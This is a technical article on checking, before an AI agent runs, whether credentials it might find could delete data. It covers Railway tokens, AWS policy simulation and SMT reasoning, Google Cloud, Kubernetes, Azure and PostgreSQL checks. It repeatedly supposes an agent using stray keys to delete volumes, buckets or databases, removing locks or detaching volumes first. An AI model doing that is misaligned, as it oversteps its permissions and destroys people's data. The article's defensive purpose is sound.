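Writing this logic for every provider is a lot of work, but some of it already exists in TruffleHog, Truffle Security's tool for finding leaked secrets. Its `analyze` command identifies a key's owner, the resources the key can reach and its permissions on them.

Ayrey argues that permissions and resources need to be read together, because a dangerous permission that applies to nothing poses no risk. The same permission can matter far more for one token owner than for another. A senior developer may have gained access to hundreds of repositories over a decade, and a classic GitHub token gives access to all of them, even if the job needed only one.

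TruffleHog determines a key's permissions by using the key itself. According to Truffle Security's *Self-discovery analyzers*, it reads scopes from headers and API endpoints, makes calls that change nothing, and sends malformed requests to see whether the service returns a permission error. An optional log records every API call the analysis makes, so users can review what the tool did with a production key.

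This goes well beyond agentcheck's test for whether a key is present. For the restricted OpenAI key in the earlier example, it could replace a general HIGH rating with a list of what the key allows. TruffleHog also covers MySQL and Postgres logins.

The command's main limitation is that it can analyze only some kinds of key. At launch, it handled about 30, chosen because they leaked most often, while TruffleHog could detect more than 800 others. Truffle Security's *TruffleHog Analyze* now advertises more than 40 online services, plus separate analysis for AWS and Google Cloud. According to the company's *Analyze secrets*, the cloud analysis connects to the customer's cloud environment, which takes more setup than pasting in a key.

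The free version is also interactive, and the user has to paste in one secret at a time. That works better for investigating a leak than for checking credentials before every session. But the analyzers for some popular key types are open source, so a developer could connect them to a search like agentcheck's and analyze each credential as the search finds it.

### Railway's scopes cover where, and mostly not what

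Reading a token's scope may not settle whether the token can delete data. A GitHub scope such as `delete_repo` describes an action, but the scopes of most Railway tokens specify only the account, workspace or project that the token can access.

| Token | Where it works | What it may do there | Query that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can reach | Whatever the owner's role allows | `me` returns a name and email address |
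| Workspace | Every project in one workspace | Roughly what a workspace admin may do | `me` fails, and `workspace` succeeds |
| Project | One environment in one project | No documented limit on actions | `projectToken` returns the project and environment IDs |
| OAuth | Workspaces or projects the user selected | What a viewer, member or admin may do, up to the user's own role | No query that settles it, since `me` can also succeed |

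Identifying a token takes at most three requests, which fits within even the free plan's limit of 100 an hour, but the check can go wrong in several ways. The `workspace` query needs a workspace ID, which the tool has to get elsewhere. A project token works only in its own header, `Project-Access-Token`, so a tool that sent it in the usual header could wrongly report it as invalid.

When Railway refuses a query, it still returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, and puts the refusal in the body of the reply. A tool that read only the status code would count every refusal as access. The refusal's error code, `INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR`, also covers unexpected faults, so the tool has to look for the message "Not Authorized".

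Failed test queries can lead people to create broader tokens. Weber, a customer who wanted to manage scheduled jobs and monitor deployments on one project, found that the `me` query failed with his workspace tokens. Someone on the forum told him to create an account token, which would have access to all his workspaces. He could have tested his existing tokens with a `workspace` query instead.

Workspace tokens are an exception to the rule that a token can't do more than the person behind it. Railway offers some larger customers access groups, which control which projects each member can see. A workspace token belongs to no group, so it can reach every project even with access groups turned on. Someone who can open only one project in the dashboard could therefore delete another with a workspace token found in a file. Looking up that person's role would wrongly suggest that the other projects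 are safe.

There is less evidence about project tokens. The PocketOS incident prompted a writer for The Daily WTF to create one, and the writer found no step for choosing its permissions. The writer concluded that the token could do anything within its environment, but doesn't report trying to delete anything with it.

OAuth tokens come closest to limiting actions. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin levels, each matching a role in the dashboard. A viewer token presumably can't delete a volume, but the levels are coarse. Railway didn't announce these tokens for outside applications until January 2026. Before that, users had to create an API key by hand and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions" (Railway, 2026). Keys from that period may still be in configuration files.

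For Railway, then, the tool has to judge most tokens by what they can reach. It should treat a workspace token as able to delete every volume in the workspace. For a project token, it can take the environment ID from the reply and list the volumes in that environment. If the production database is on one of them, the tool should assume the token can delete the database.

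## Computing the answer from the provider's policies

A tool has to judge most Railway tokens by what they can reach, but on AWS it can compute from the policies whether a particular deletion would succeed. It can simulate one request at a time or have a solver search all possible requests for one that the policies allow but should not. Neither method sends a deletion request, so the check doesn't put data at risk. The answer can be wrong if the tool doesn't have all the relevant policies, and it often doesn't.

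### How AWS decides a request

AWS refuses every request by default, except those from the account's root user, which starts with full access. Any other request succeeds only if some policy allows it. One applicable `Deny` statement in any policy overrides every `Allow` statement. AWS (2025) calls this an explicit deny and calls the default refusal an implicit deny.

Six kinds of policy can affect the same request. Two of them apply across an organization, a group of AWS accounts that a company manages together.

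| Policy | What it governs | Can it grant access? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | What a user, group or role may do | Yes |
| Resource-based policy | Who may use a resource, such as a bucket or an encryption key | Yes |
| Service control policy (SCP) | The most that users and roles in an organization's accounts may do | No |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | The most that anyone may do to resources in an organization's accounts | No |
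| Permissions boundary | The most that one user or role may do | No |
| Session policy | The most that one temporary login may do | No |

The policies that can't grant access only set upper limits. An action has to fall within every limit that applies, and it still needs an `Allow` from an identity-based or resource-based policy. A tool can therefore raise a false alarm if it overlooks a limit, or give a false all-clear if it overlooks a policy that grants access.

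Within one account, an `Allow` in either an identity-based or a resource-based policy is usually enough to permit a request. A bucket's policy can therefore let a user delete objects even if none of the user's own policies mentions the bucket. If the bucket policy names the user directly, the user can delete objects even when their permissions boundary leaves the action out, unless a policy explicitly denies it. But an encryption key's own policy has to allow the caller, and so does a role's trust policy, which lists who may take on the role. When the caller and the resource belong to different accounts, the caller's identity-based policy and the resource's policy both have to allow the request.

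### An example credential

Suppose a developer has left an access key where an AI agent can read it. The key belongs to an invented user called `deploy-agent`, whose only identity-based policy is this one:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::acme-uploads",
                   "arn:aws:s3:::acme-uploads/*"]
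    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/env": "staging"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/db-admin"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement allows every S3 action on one bucket and its contents. The second allows deleting a volume only if its `env` tag is `staging`. The third lets the user assume the role `db-admin`, which means exchanging its key for a temporary login with that role's permissions. The company's organization also has an SCP that denies `s3:DeleteBucket` in every account and allows everything else.

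The tool needs to know whether this key can delete the bucket, the objects in it, a volume or a database.

### Simulating the request

AWS's *SimulatePrincipalPolicy* documents an API call that answers such questions. The tool names a user, group or role, and AWS gathers the policies attached to it, including those of any groups a user belongs to. The tool also lists the actions and resources to test, identifying each resource by its Amazon Resource Name (ARN). On the command line, the question about the objects looks like this:

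```
aws iam simulate-principal-policy \
  --policy-source-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/deploy-agent \
  --action-names s3:DeleteObject \
  --resource-arns "arn:aws:s3:::acme-uploads/*"
```

The tool can also supply context values, which are facts about the request that a policy's conditions may test, such as the caller's IP address or the tags on a volume. It can add policies as text, so someone could try a narrower policy before attaching it.

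The tool can get the user's ARN by calling `GetCallerIdentity` with the key it found, but it can't run the simulation with that key because `deploy-agent`, like most narrow credentials, lacks the `iam:SimulatePrincipalPolicy` permission. AWS warns that the simulation discloses other users' permissions, which gives administrators a reason to restrict it. The tool therefore needs a second identity that can read permissions, and if it has none, it should report the result as unknown. The second identity should have no write access, because the agent may be able to find its credentials too.

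For each action, the reply contains one of three decisions: `allowed`, `explicitDeny` or `implicitDeny`. It can also identify the statements behind the decision, report whether a permissions boundary or an organization's policy allowed the action, and list any context values that the simulation needed but didn't have. Under the rules AWS documents, the questions about `deploy-agent` would produce these results:

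| Question | Action tested | `env` tag supplied | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the bucket | `s3:DeleteBucket` | None | `explicitDeny` | The SCP denies it |
| Delete its objects | `s3:DeleteObject` | None | `allowed` | The first statement allows it |
| Delete a volume | `ec2:DeleteVolume` | None | `implicitDeny` | The simulation has no tag value to test |
| Delete a volume | `ec2:DeleteVolume` | `staging` | `allowed` | The second statement allows it |
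| Delete a volume | `ec2:DeleteVolume` | `production` | `implicitDeny` | The tag doesn't match |
| Delete a database | `rds:DeleteDBInstance` | None | `implicitDeny` | No statement allows it |

The SCP protects very little, because `s3:*` also covers `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, so the agent could still remove every object, including old versions. A tool that tested only `s3:DeleteBucket` would correctly report that the agent can't delete the bucket, but it would miss that the agent can delete everything inside.

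The database result is correct for the user's own permissions, but it doesn't cover what the user could do after assuming `db-admin`. The tool has to check that separately.

### How a missing tag makes a volume look safe

If the tool doesn't supply a tag value, the simulator doesn't look one up. According to AWS's *How to simulate policies*, the simulation still runs, returns an implicit deny and lists the missing key. For `deploy-agent`, the missing key is `aws:ResourceTag/env`.

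A tool that reads only the decision would therefore get `implicitDeny` for both the database and the volume. The database result means that none of the user's policies allows the deletion, but the volume result means only that the simulator had no tag to test. If the real volume carries the `staging` tag, the agent can delete it even though the tool reported that it couldn't. The volume might hold important data, for instance because someone promoted a staging server to production and never changed its tags.

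The tool should treat an implicit deny with missing values as unknown. Before the simulation, it can call `GetContextKeysForPrincipalPolicy` to find out which context keys the principal's policies use. It can then look up each volume's tags and supply the real values. If it can't read the tags, it can supply `staging` to learn the most that the policy could permit, and warn that the credential can delete any volume with that tag. A dry run with the credential itself can show whether it can delete a particular volume, because AWS then uses the volume's actual tags.

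Conditions in SCPs are harder to handle because AWS doesn't report missing keys that only an SCP refers to. Akaike (2026), in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*, tested an SCP that denies every action outside AWS's Tokyo region. For reading an S3 object, the simulator returned `explicitDeny` when the region was set to `us-east-1` and `allowed` when it was set to Tokyo. A tool that left the region out could get a denial with no sign that a value was missing.

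The tool should therefore always supply the resource's region and other values that SCPs commonly test. AWS fills in some values itself, such as the principal's account and organization. The API accepts values for the rest, but the web console can't set a key that appears only in an SCP.

### What changed in July 2026

AWS updated the simulator on 30 July 2026. Before then, according to Akaike, it could include SCPs but didn't evaluate conditional ones correctly. It now evaluates their conditions and the resources they cover.

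Correct handling of SCPs had become more important since AWS gave them the full IAM policy language the previous September (AWS, 2025). SCPs can now use conditions and name individual resources as flexibly as ordinary IAM policies. For example, a company could allow its accounts to delete only certain volumes. An older simulation might have reported a permitted deletion as blocked, or a blocked one as permitted.

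The update also changed the format of the results, which could break existing checks. AWS's *EvaluationResult* explains that the simulator now returns one result per action, however many resources the tool asks about, and that the top-level decision is the most restrictive across all of them. Suppose the tool asks whether `deploy-agent` can delete objects in `acme-uploads` and in another bucket that it has no access to. The top-level decision is `implicitDeny`, although the agent could empty `acme-uploads`. The `allowed` decision appears only in a nested list called `ResourceSpecificResults`. A tool that reads only the top-level decision will miss this access whenever the list also includes a resource the agent can't delete from, so it should read the nested list or ask about one resource at a time.

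Leaving out the resources makes the simulation default to all resources, so a permission that covers only one bucket probably won't show up as allowed. Long replies also arrive in pages of 100 items by default, so a tool that reads only the first page may miss an allowed deletion on a later one.

`PolicyExclusionList` helps explain a refusal by letting the caller run the simulation without certain policies. In Classmethod's *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026), the test user had a policy that allowed reading S3 objects, an inline policy that denied it and a permissions boundary that didn't include it. The first result was `explicitDeny`. Excluding the inline policy changed it to `implicitDeny`, and excluding the boundary as well changed it to `allowed`.

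A checking tool could use the same method to count the safeguards that prevent a credential from deleting a resource. For `deploy-agent`, excluding the SCP should change the bucket result from `explicitDeny` to `allowed`, so the organization's policy is the only thing preventing the deletion. Classmethod lists SCPs among the policies that callers can exclude but didn't test excluding one.

### Where the simulator still errs

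AWS recommends checking simulated results against the live environment, and its *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* lists several known differences between the two. It doesn't specify whether each difference makes the simulator overstate or understate what the credentials can do, but the policy evaluation rules mostly determine this.

| Gap | Effect on the simulation | Likely error |
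|---|---|---|
| Resource control policies | The simulator ignores a limit | False alarm |
| VPC endpoint policies, which restrict traffic through a private connection to AWS | The simulator may ignore a limit | False alarm |
| Role chaining, in which a login for one role assumes another | The result may not include what the later role can do | False all-clear |
| Resource-based policies, which the API doesn't fetch | The simulator misses an `Allow` | False all-clear |
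| The same resource-based policies | The simulator misses a `Deny` | False alarm |
| Assumed-role sessions, which the tool can't name as the caller | The simulator misses limits on the session | False alarm |
| The same sessions | The simulator misses access granted to the session by name | False all-clear |

If the company had an RCP that denied deleting objects in `acme-uploads`, the simulation would still return `allowed`. The user would get an unnecessary warning but lose no data.

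An alarm about a deletion that an endpoint policy would block may still be correct. The policy affects only requests that pass through that endpoint, and an agent using the same key on a laptop might reach AWS by another route. The tool shouldn't downgrade the alarm because of an endpoint policy unless something else forces all requests through that endpoint.

Simulating `deploy-agent` can show that it is allowed to assume `db-admin`, but not whether `db-admin` can delete databases or assume a third role that can. Because of this role chaining, each role needs its own simulation. The simulator also doesn't fetch the trust policy of `db-admin`, so an `allowed` result for `sts:AssumeRole` is a false alarm if that policy doesn't accept `deploy-agent`.

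Resource-based policies cause the more dangerous errors. Suppose the company also has a bucket called `acme-archive`, whose policy lets `deploy-agent` delete objects. The user's own policy doesn't mention this bucket, so the simulation returns `implicitDeny`, but the live service would allow the deletion. Classmethod showed the same effect with reads. It excluded every identity-based permission, and the simulation returned `allowed` when the request included a bucket policy that named the user and `implicitDeny` when the request left that policy out.

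To avoid this, the tool has to fetch each bucket's policy and pass it in the `ResourcePolicy` field. It should do this one bucket at a time, because the simulator treats every resource in the request as if it had the same policy. The console can retrieve the policies of S3 buckets, message queues, notification topics and Glacier archive vaults, but according to Akaike, it has no field for the account that owns a resource, so it treats another company's bucket as part of the user's own account. It can then return `allowed` even though the owner has granted nothing.

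Leaving out an encryption key's own policy tends to cause false alarms. An identity-based policy may allow `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` on a key whose own policy doesn't give the caller access. The simulator would return `allowed`, but AWS would refuse the request.

The simulator covers roles less well than users. AWS says that it doesn't support resource-based policies for roles. Akaike nevertheless gave it a bucket policy in a cross-account test of two roles, and it returned `allowed` for the role that the policy named and `implicitDeny` for the other, as AWS's rules predict. A tool shouldn't rely on this, because AWS could change unsupported behaviour without notice.

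When a credential is a temporary login for a role, `GetCallerIdentity` returns the session's ARN. The simulator doesn't accept session ARNs, so the tool has to simulate the underlying role instead. If whoever created the session attached a policy that blocks all deletions, the simulation will miss it and raise a false alarm. It will also miss a bucket policy that grants access to that session by name, though such policies are probably rare.

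### Searching every possible request

A simulation tests one request, so someone has to choose the tag, region and resource. A solver can treat these as variables and check whether any combination of values would allow a deletion.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, the tool AWS built for this purpose. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula with unknowns, such as strings and numbers, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

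Zelkova turns a policy into a formula that is true for every request the policy grants:

```
policy = (some Allow statement matches)
         AND NOT (some Deny statement matches)
```

A statement matches if the principal, action and resource all match and every condition holds. For an ordinary condition such as `StringEquals`, the formula requires that the request contain the key and that the key have one of the listed values. Since the principal is always `deploy-agent` here, its policy becomes:

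```
S = action matches "s3:*"
    AND (resource = "acme-uploads"
         OR resource matches "acme-uploads/*")

V = action = "ec2:DeleteVolume"
    AND envTagExists
    AND envTag = "staging"

R = action = "sts:AssumeRole"
    AND resource = "db-admin"

policy = S OR V OR R
```

To find out whether the policy can permit deleting a volume, the tool adds the forbidden action:

```
(S OR V OR R) AND action = "ec2:DeleteVolume"
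```

The solver can satisfy this by setting `envTagExists` to true and `envTag` to `staging`. It finds the value missing from the simulation, so a forgotten tag can't make the volume look safe. If the forbidden action is `rds:DeleteDBInstance`, there is no solution, because `S`, `V` and `R` each require some other action. This proves that the policy doesn't grant database deletion under any tag, region or time of day.

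Zelkova's basic operation checks whether policy Y allows every request that policy X allows. This holds exactly when no request satisfies `X AND NOT Y`. If Y allows everything except a list of forbidden actions, `NOT Y` matches only those actions, and the check becomes the search above.

The extra variable for whether a tag exists can change the answer. If the author of the `deploy-agent` policy had written `StringEqualsIfExists` instead of `StringEquals`, the condition would become:

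```
envTagExists IMPLIES envTag = "staging"
```

This is true for any volume without an `env` tag, so the agent could delete every untagged volume in the account. Backes and colleagues give a similar example of a message queue that anyone can send to, even though its policy seems to accept messages from only one source. This happens because the policy's condition also holds when a request specifies no source.

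A text search through the policy could easily miss this. Some AWS customers had written checks for risky patterns, such as a wildcard in the wrong place, but the paper calls these checks unsound because they don't fully account for what the policy means. There are also too many possible requests to list them all.

Wildcards make the solver's problem PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. In practice, policies are rarely that hard. In a test of one million randomly chosen questions, published in 2018, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run before every agent session. If the solver runs out of time or Zelkova can't handle part of a policy, the result is "unknown", and a checking tool should report it as "unknown" too.

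### Checking a policy for `s3:DeleteBucket`

Customers can use this kind of reasoning through IAM Access Analyzer, which is built on Zelkova, according to HCSS's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020). AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes checks that developers can run on a policy before deploying it.

The most useful check here is `CheckAccessNotGranted`. It takes a policy document, the policy's type, and a list of actions, resources or both that the policy shouldn't grant. It returns PASS if the policy allows none of them and FAIL if it might allow some or all.

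The example in AWS's command-line reference checks that a policy grants neither `s3:DeleteBucket` nor `s3:GetBucketLocation`. The policy allows only `s3:GetObject` and `s3:ListBucket`, on one bucket and its contents, so the result is PASS. The same check would return FAIL for the `deploy-agent` policy, because `s3:*` includes both actions.

That FAIL is correct for the document but a false alarm for the credential, because the SCP denies `s3:DeleteBucket` and the check doesn't read the SCP. The simulation returned `explicitDeny` for the same question. A tool that runs both should show the user the simulator's result for the bucket, and could add that only the SCP blocks the deletion.

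The check has an advantage for volumes because it would return FAIL for `ec2:DeleteVolume` without needing a tag value. After a FAIL, the tool should look up the tags and simulate again. The check also recognizes wildcards. In AWS's walkthrough, a developer adds `dynamodb:Delete*` to a policy, and the check fails the policy because it grants `dynamodb:DeleteTable`.

According to AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted*, if the tool lists both actions and resources, the check tests whether the policy grants at least one of the actions on at least one of the resources. One call listing every destructive action in the catalogue can therefore show that a policy grants none of them. If the result is FAIL, the reply can identify the statement responsible, but it doesn't show how many of the actions the policy grants. To find out exactly which actions are allowed, the tool has to test each one separately.

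The check doesn't support exceptions such as "deleting staging volumes is fine". A team that needs one can use `CheckNoNewAccess`, which compares a policy with a reference policy. The reference could allow everything except deleting volumes without the `staging` tag. The volume statement in the `deploy-agent` policy would then pass, and the `StringEqualsIfExists` version would fail. AWS charges for each check for new access, according to its *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, so a tool that runs one for every credential at every session should track how many it runs.

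### Why one PASS does not clear a credential

A PASS applies to one policy document, but several usually govern a credential. Suppose `deploy-agent` also belongs to a group called `developers`, whose policy allows `rds:*`. The user's own policy still passes the check for `rds:DeleteDBInstance`, but the key can now delete any database in the account. The simulator would catch this because it includes group policies.

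The tool could run the check on every identity-based policy that applies to the user. If they all pass, their combination can't grant the action either. The combination grants a request only if at least one policy allows it and none denies it, and a policy that allows the request without denying it would fail its own check.

Resource-based policies are harder to combine with the rest. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why with a role called Ace in account 111 and a bucket called Photo in account 222. Ace wants to read an object in the bucket:

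- If the bucket policy grants access to account 111 but Ace has no identity-based policy, AWS refuses the request.
- If Ace's identity-based policy allows it but the bucket has no policy, AWS refuses again.
- If both policies are in place, AWS allows the request, although the bucket policy never names Ace.

Granting access to account 111 lets that account's administrators pass the permission on to Ace. A tool that checked each document separately would find that the bucket policy in the third case doesn't allow Ace. If the tool required both documents to allow Ace, it would conclude that Ace has no access. If the action were a deletion instead of a read, the tool would wrongly report that Ace couldn't perform it.

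`CheckAccessNotGranted` avoids this mistake because it doesn't take a principal as input. A bucket policy fails if it grants the action to anyone. A tool can therefore conclude that a credential can't delete a resource directly if every identity-based policy and the resource's own policy pass, provided that the tool has found all the documents that could grant access. This method produces more false alarms, because a bucket policy that lets only a backup service delete old objects would fail the check for every credential in the account.

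Barnett and colleagues built a more exact tool that models how AWS combines all these policies. It uses Zelkova for the individual documents and tracks how permissions pass from an account to its users and roles. On about 1,500 test cases, its answers always matched those of AWS's live authorization code. It answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds. When the paper appeared, the tool was an internal AWS service, and the company was building versions for customers.

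The researchers wrote an equivalent from AWS's documentation as part of their testing, and it differed from the live code in two edge cases. One involved permissions boundaries combined with `NotPrincipal`, an element that applies a statement to everyone except the principals it lists. AWS has since corrected the documentation, but an outside developer would not have had the live code to test against, as the researchers did.

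## Testing permissions with the credential itself

Outside developers can't run AWS's authorization code themselves, but anyone who holds a credential can have the live service run it. The tool signs in with the credential it found and sends a capability probe, a request that tests whether an action is allowed. The provider checks the request against its current policies, including any the tool has never seen, so the tool usually doesn't need a second identity to read them.

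The drawback is that the tool acts as the credential's owner, so its requests may appear in the provider's logs under the owner's name, which could be a colleague's. Providers also differ in which permissions they let the tool test, and some offer no test for their most destructive calls.

### Google Cloud's `testIamPermissions`

Most Google Cloud resources have a method called `testIamPermissions()`. According to Google Cloud's *Test permissions for custom user interfaces*, the request names a resource and a set of permissions, and the reply lists the ones the caller has. Google's example tests whether a caller can read or delete a project:

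```
POST https://cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/v1/projects/PROJECT_ID:testIamPermissions

{
  "permissions": [
    "resourcemanager.projects.get",
    "resourcemanager.projects.delete"
  ]
}
```

The reply contains only the first permission, so this caller can't delete the project:

```json
{
  "permissions": ["resourcemanager.projects.get"]
}
```

Deleting a project also removes the storage and databases inside it, so `resourcemanager.projects.delete` belongs in the catalogue next to the narrower permissions.

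The caller needs no IAM role to run the test, so it works even for credentials with very few permissions. On AWS, by contrast, `deploy-agent` couldn't simulate its own permissions.

Google Cloud's reference page *Method* describes the permission test in Eventarc, a service that passes events between applications. The test request can't contain wildcards such as `storage.*`, so the tool has to name every destructive permission in its catalogue.

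If the resource doesn't exist, the reply is an empty set instead of a `NOT_FOUND` error. A tool that misspells a project's name therefore gets the same reply as one whose credential has no access, and could wrongly report that the credential can't delete the project. To reduce this risk, the tool can also test for a harmless permission that the credential probably has, such as `resourcemanager.projects.get`. If the reply lists that permission but not the delete permission, the project exists and the credential lacks the delete permission. If the reply is empty, the tool should report the result as unknown until it has confirmed the name some other way.

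Google Cloud also warns that the method is for building user interfaces and command-line tools, "not for authorization checking", and that it may "fail open" without warning. Google repeats this for another of its services. A check that fails open reports a permission as granted when something goes wrong. That would be dangerous in a program that used the reply to decide whether to let someone delete a bucket. In a checking tool, it would cause a false alarm, and the live service would still refuse the deletion. The warning is therefore less serious here, although it doesn't rule out the opposite error, in which the check misses a permission the credential has.

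A tool can also test the wrong credential. Google Cloud's code samples use Application Default Credentials, where the library looks for a login in standard places. A tool copied from those samples would test whichever login the library found, which may not be the key in an old `.env` file, so it should load each key explicitly.

Smaller companies can offer similar tests. Whop is a platform for selling digital products, and its *List Permissions* page describes an API call that shows which permissions the calling credential has on a resource. The call works with user sessions, OAuth tokens and API keys. If Railway had offered such a call, PocketOS could have checked directly whether its token allowed `volumeDelete`.

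### Kubernetes access reviews

On Kubernetes, the equivalent command is `kubectl auth can-i`. This one tests whether a login called `deploy` can delete a database's claim on its disk:

```
kubectl auth can-i delete persistentvolumeclaims/orders-db \
  --namespace prod --user deploy
```

The command prints `yes` or `no`. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, the command sends a SelfSubjectAccessReview request to the cluster and works with any authorization system the cluster might use. Red Hat's *Authorization APIs* adds that users should always be able to check their own access. Kubernetes' *kubectl auth* lists a `--user` option that selects a login from the kubeconfig file, so the command can test every identity there.

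A badly worded question can produce a false all-clear:

- **Verb.** Kubernetes uses `delete` for one object and `deletecollection` for a group of them. A credential may have either without the other, so the tool should test both.
- **Name.** A role may allow deleting only `orders-db`. A question about claims in general would then get a `no`.
- **Namespace.** A namespace is a named section of a cluster. If a tool calls the API directly and leaves the namespace blank, the question covers all namespaces at once. A credential that can delete every claim in `prod` but nothing elsewhere would get a `no`.

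The tool should also test `delete` on `namespaces`, because deleting a namespace deletes the claims inside it.

A `yes` can be a false alarm because the access review doesn't cover admission controllers, which Kubernetes runs after authorization and which can reject a request because of the contents of a particular object. Clusters that consult an outside authorization service may also reuse its earlier decisions, by default for five minutes after an approval and thirty seconds after a refusal. The review may therefore still return `yes` for a few minutes after the permission is removed, though the agent could probably use the saved approval during that time too.

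A second request, the SelfSubjectRulesReview, lists what the caller may do in a namespace. This is faster than testing actions one by one, but the list can have gaps. Kubernetes' *SubjectRulesReviewStatus* explains that the reply sets `incomplete` to true when rules are missing, most often because an external authorizer can't list its own. Rules only add permissions, so the tool can rely on any permission listed, even when the list is incomplete, but it can't treat a missing permission as a denial. The tool should warn about the destructive actions on the list and run `can-i` for the rest of the catalogue.

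Red Hat says that interfaces may use the rules review to show or hide buttons, and that users may use it to understand their own permissions, but that outside systems shouldn't use it to make authorization decisions. Checking a credential before an agent starts is close to a user reviewing their own permissions, as long as the tool doesn't approve the credential based on the rules review alone.

These reviews change nothing in the cluster, but they can look suspicious. RBAC Atlas' *Create SelfSubjectRulesReviews (Discover Own Permissions)* rates the right to run a rules review as low risk and tags it as reconnaissance, because an intruder could use it to find out what a stolen login can do. A company that monitors for intruders should know that the tool sends the same requests.

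### Azure's permission listing

Azure also returns a list. Microsoft describes the action `Microsoft.Authorization/permissions/read` as listing all the permissions the caller has at a given scope, such as a subscription, a resource group or a single resource. The documentation for idem-azurerm, a third-party client, describes a version of the call for one resource, identified by name, type and resource group.

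The listing requires its own permission, which a narrow custom role may lack. A refusal from Azure doesn't show whether the credential can delete anything, so the tool should report the result as unknown.

The tool also has to interpret the list. Azure roles can use wildcards, so a credential may be able to delete disks even if `Microsoft.Compute/disks/delete` isn't listed. Roles can also have exclusions, but an exclusion in one role doesn't cancel a permission from another, so the tool should work out what each role allows before combining them.

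An Azure resource lock can prevent a deletion that the caller's roles allow, which would make the alarm false. Removing a lock requires a separate permission, `Microsoft.Authorization/locks/delete`. If the credential also has that permission, the agent could remove the lock first, so the tool should keep the alarm.

### SQL privileges and ownership

A tool logged in to a database can check the login's privileges with ordinary read-only queries. PostgreSQL's *System Information Functions and Operators* describes `has_table_privilege`, which takes a table and a privilege and returns true or false. It accepts `DELETE` and `TRUNCATE`, which remove rows, and `UPDATE`, which can overwrite them. It doesn't accept `DROP`, so the tool has to check ownership instead.

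According to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, the right to destroy an object comes with owning it and cannot be granted or revoked separately, but members of the owning role can inherit that right. The tool therefore has to check role membership as well as the owner's name.

PostgreSQL's *DROP TABLE* page now says that a table's owner and the owner of its schema (the named group that contains the table) can both drop it. An older version of the page named only the table's owner. Rice (2011) pointed this out in *DROP TABLE can be issued by schema owner*, a post to a PostgreSQL mailing list, and noted that another page said a schema's owner could drop the schema and its contents. A tool built from the older page would have reported some logins as harmless when they could drop every table in a schema.

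This query covers both privileges and ownership for the current login:

```sql
SELECT c.oid::regclass AS table_name,
       has_table_privilege(c.oid, 'DELETE, TRUNCATE')
         OR has_any_column_privilege(c.oid, 'UPDATE')
         AS can_destroy_rows,
       pg_has_role(c.relowner, 'USAGE, SET')
         OR pg_has_role(n.nspowner, 'USAGE, SET')
         AS can_drop
FROM pg_class c
JOIN pg_namespace n ON n.oid = c.relnamespace
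WHERE c.relkind IN ('r', 'p')
  AND n.nspname NOT IN ('pg_catalog', 'information_schema');
```

A function given a comma-separated list of privileges returns true if the login has any one of them. The query tests `UPDATE` by column because a login may have that privilege on only one column, such as `price`. `has_table_privilege` would return false for this login even though it could overwrite every price in the table.

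The `pg_has_role` tests check whether the login can act as the owner of the table or its schema. The login can drop the table if it already has either owner's privileges (`USAGE`) or can switch to that owner's role to get them (`SET`).

`can_destroy_rows` may overstate the danger, because PostgreSQL can restrict a login to certain rows of a table. The function `row_security_active` shows whether such a restriction applies. The query also covers only the database the tool is connected to, so the tool has to repeat it for each database the login can open. `has_database_privilege` doesn't show whether the login can run `DROP DATABASE`, which again depends on ownership.

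### A dry run for `deploy-agent`

A dry run sends a real request, unlike the methods so far, which query permissions. A flag on the request makes the service check authorization and then stop. EC2 supports dry runs for `DeleteVolume` and `DeleteSnapshot`, among other operations. According to AWS's *DeleteVolume* documentation, the reply is `DryRunOperation` if the caller has the required permissions and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not.

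Both replies are errors, so a tool has to read the error code to tell them apart. A tool that treats every error as a refusal would report every volume as safe.

The simulation of `deploy-agent` couldn't settle whether the key can delete a particular volume, because it had no `env` tag to test. A dry run needs only the volume's ID:

```
aws ec2 delete-volume \
  --volume-id vol-1234567890abcdef0 \
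  --dry-run --profile deploy-agent
```

AWS reads the volume's actual tag. If the tag is `staging`, AWS returns `DryRunOperation`, which means the agent can delete the volume, whatever data it now holds. If the tag is `production`, AWS returns `UnauthorizedOperation`.

The dry run also applies limits that the simulator leaves out, such as resource control policies and policies attached to a temporary login. The tool should send the dry-run request from the agent's own environment, because some limits depend on where a request comes from.

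The tool still has to find the volumes, and `deploy-agent` isn't allowed to list them, so the IDs have to come from another identity, from the user, or from the project's files. Each dry run covers one volume, and its result is valid only until someone changes the policies or the tags. AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2* warns that users who can edit a resource's tags may be able to get around a rule based on them. `deploy-agent` has no permission to edit tags, so it couldn't relabel a production volume as staging.

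Policy changes may not take effect for several minutes, and AWS recommends waiting five minutes before testing one. A user who narrows a credential's permissions and immediately repeats the dry run may see the old result. When a dry run fails, the reply includes an encoded explanation, which the user can decode by calling `DecodeAuthorizationMessage`.

A `DryRunOperation` reply doesn't guarantee that the deletion would work right away. AWS describes the dry-run flag as a permissions check, and EC2 deletes a volume only if it isn't attached to a server. The tool should therefore also dry-run `DetachVolume`, because the attachment doesn't protect the volume if the credential can detach it and then delete it.

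### If the flag goes missing

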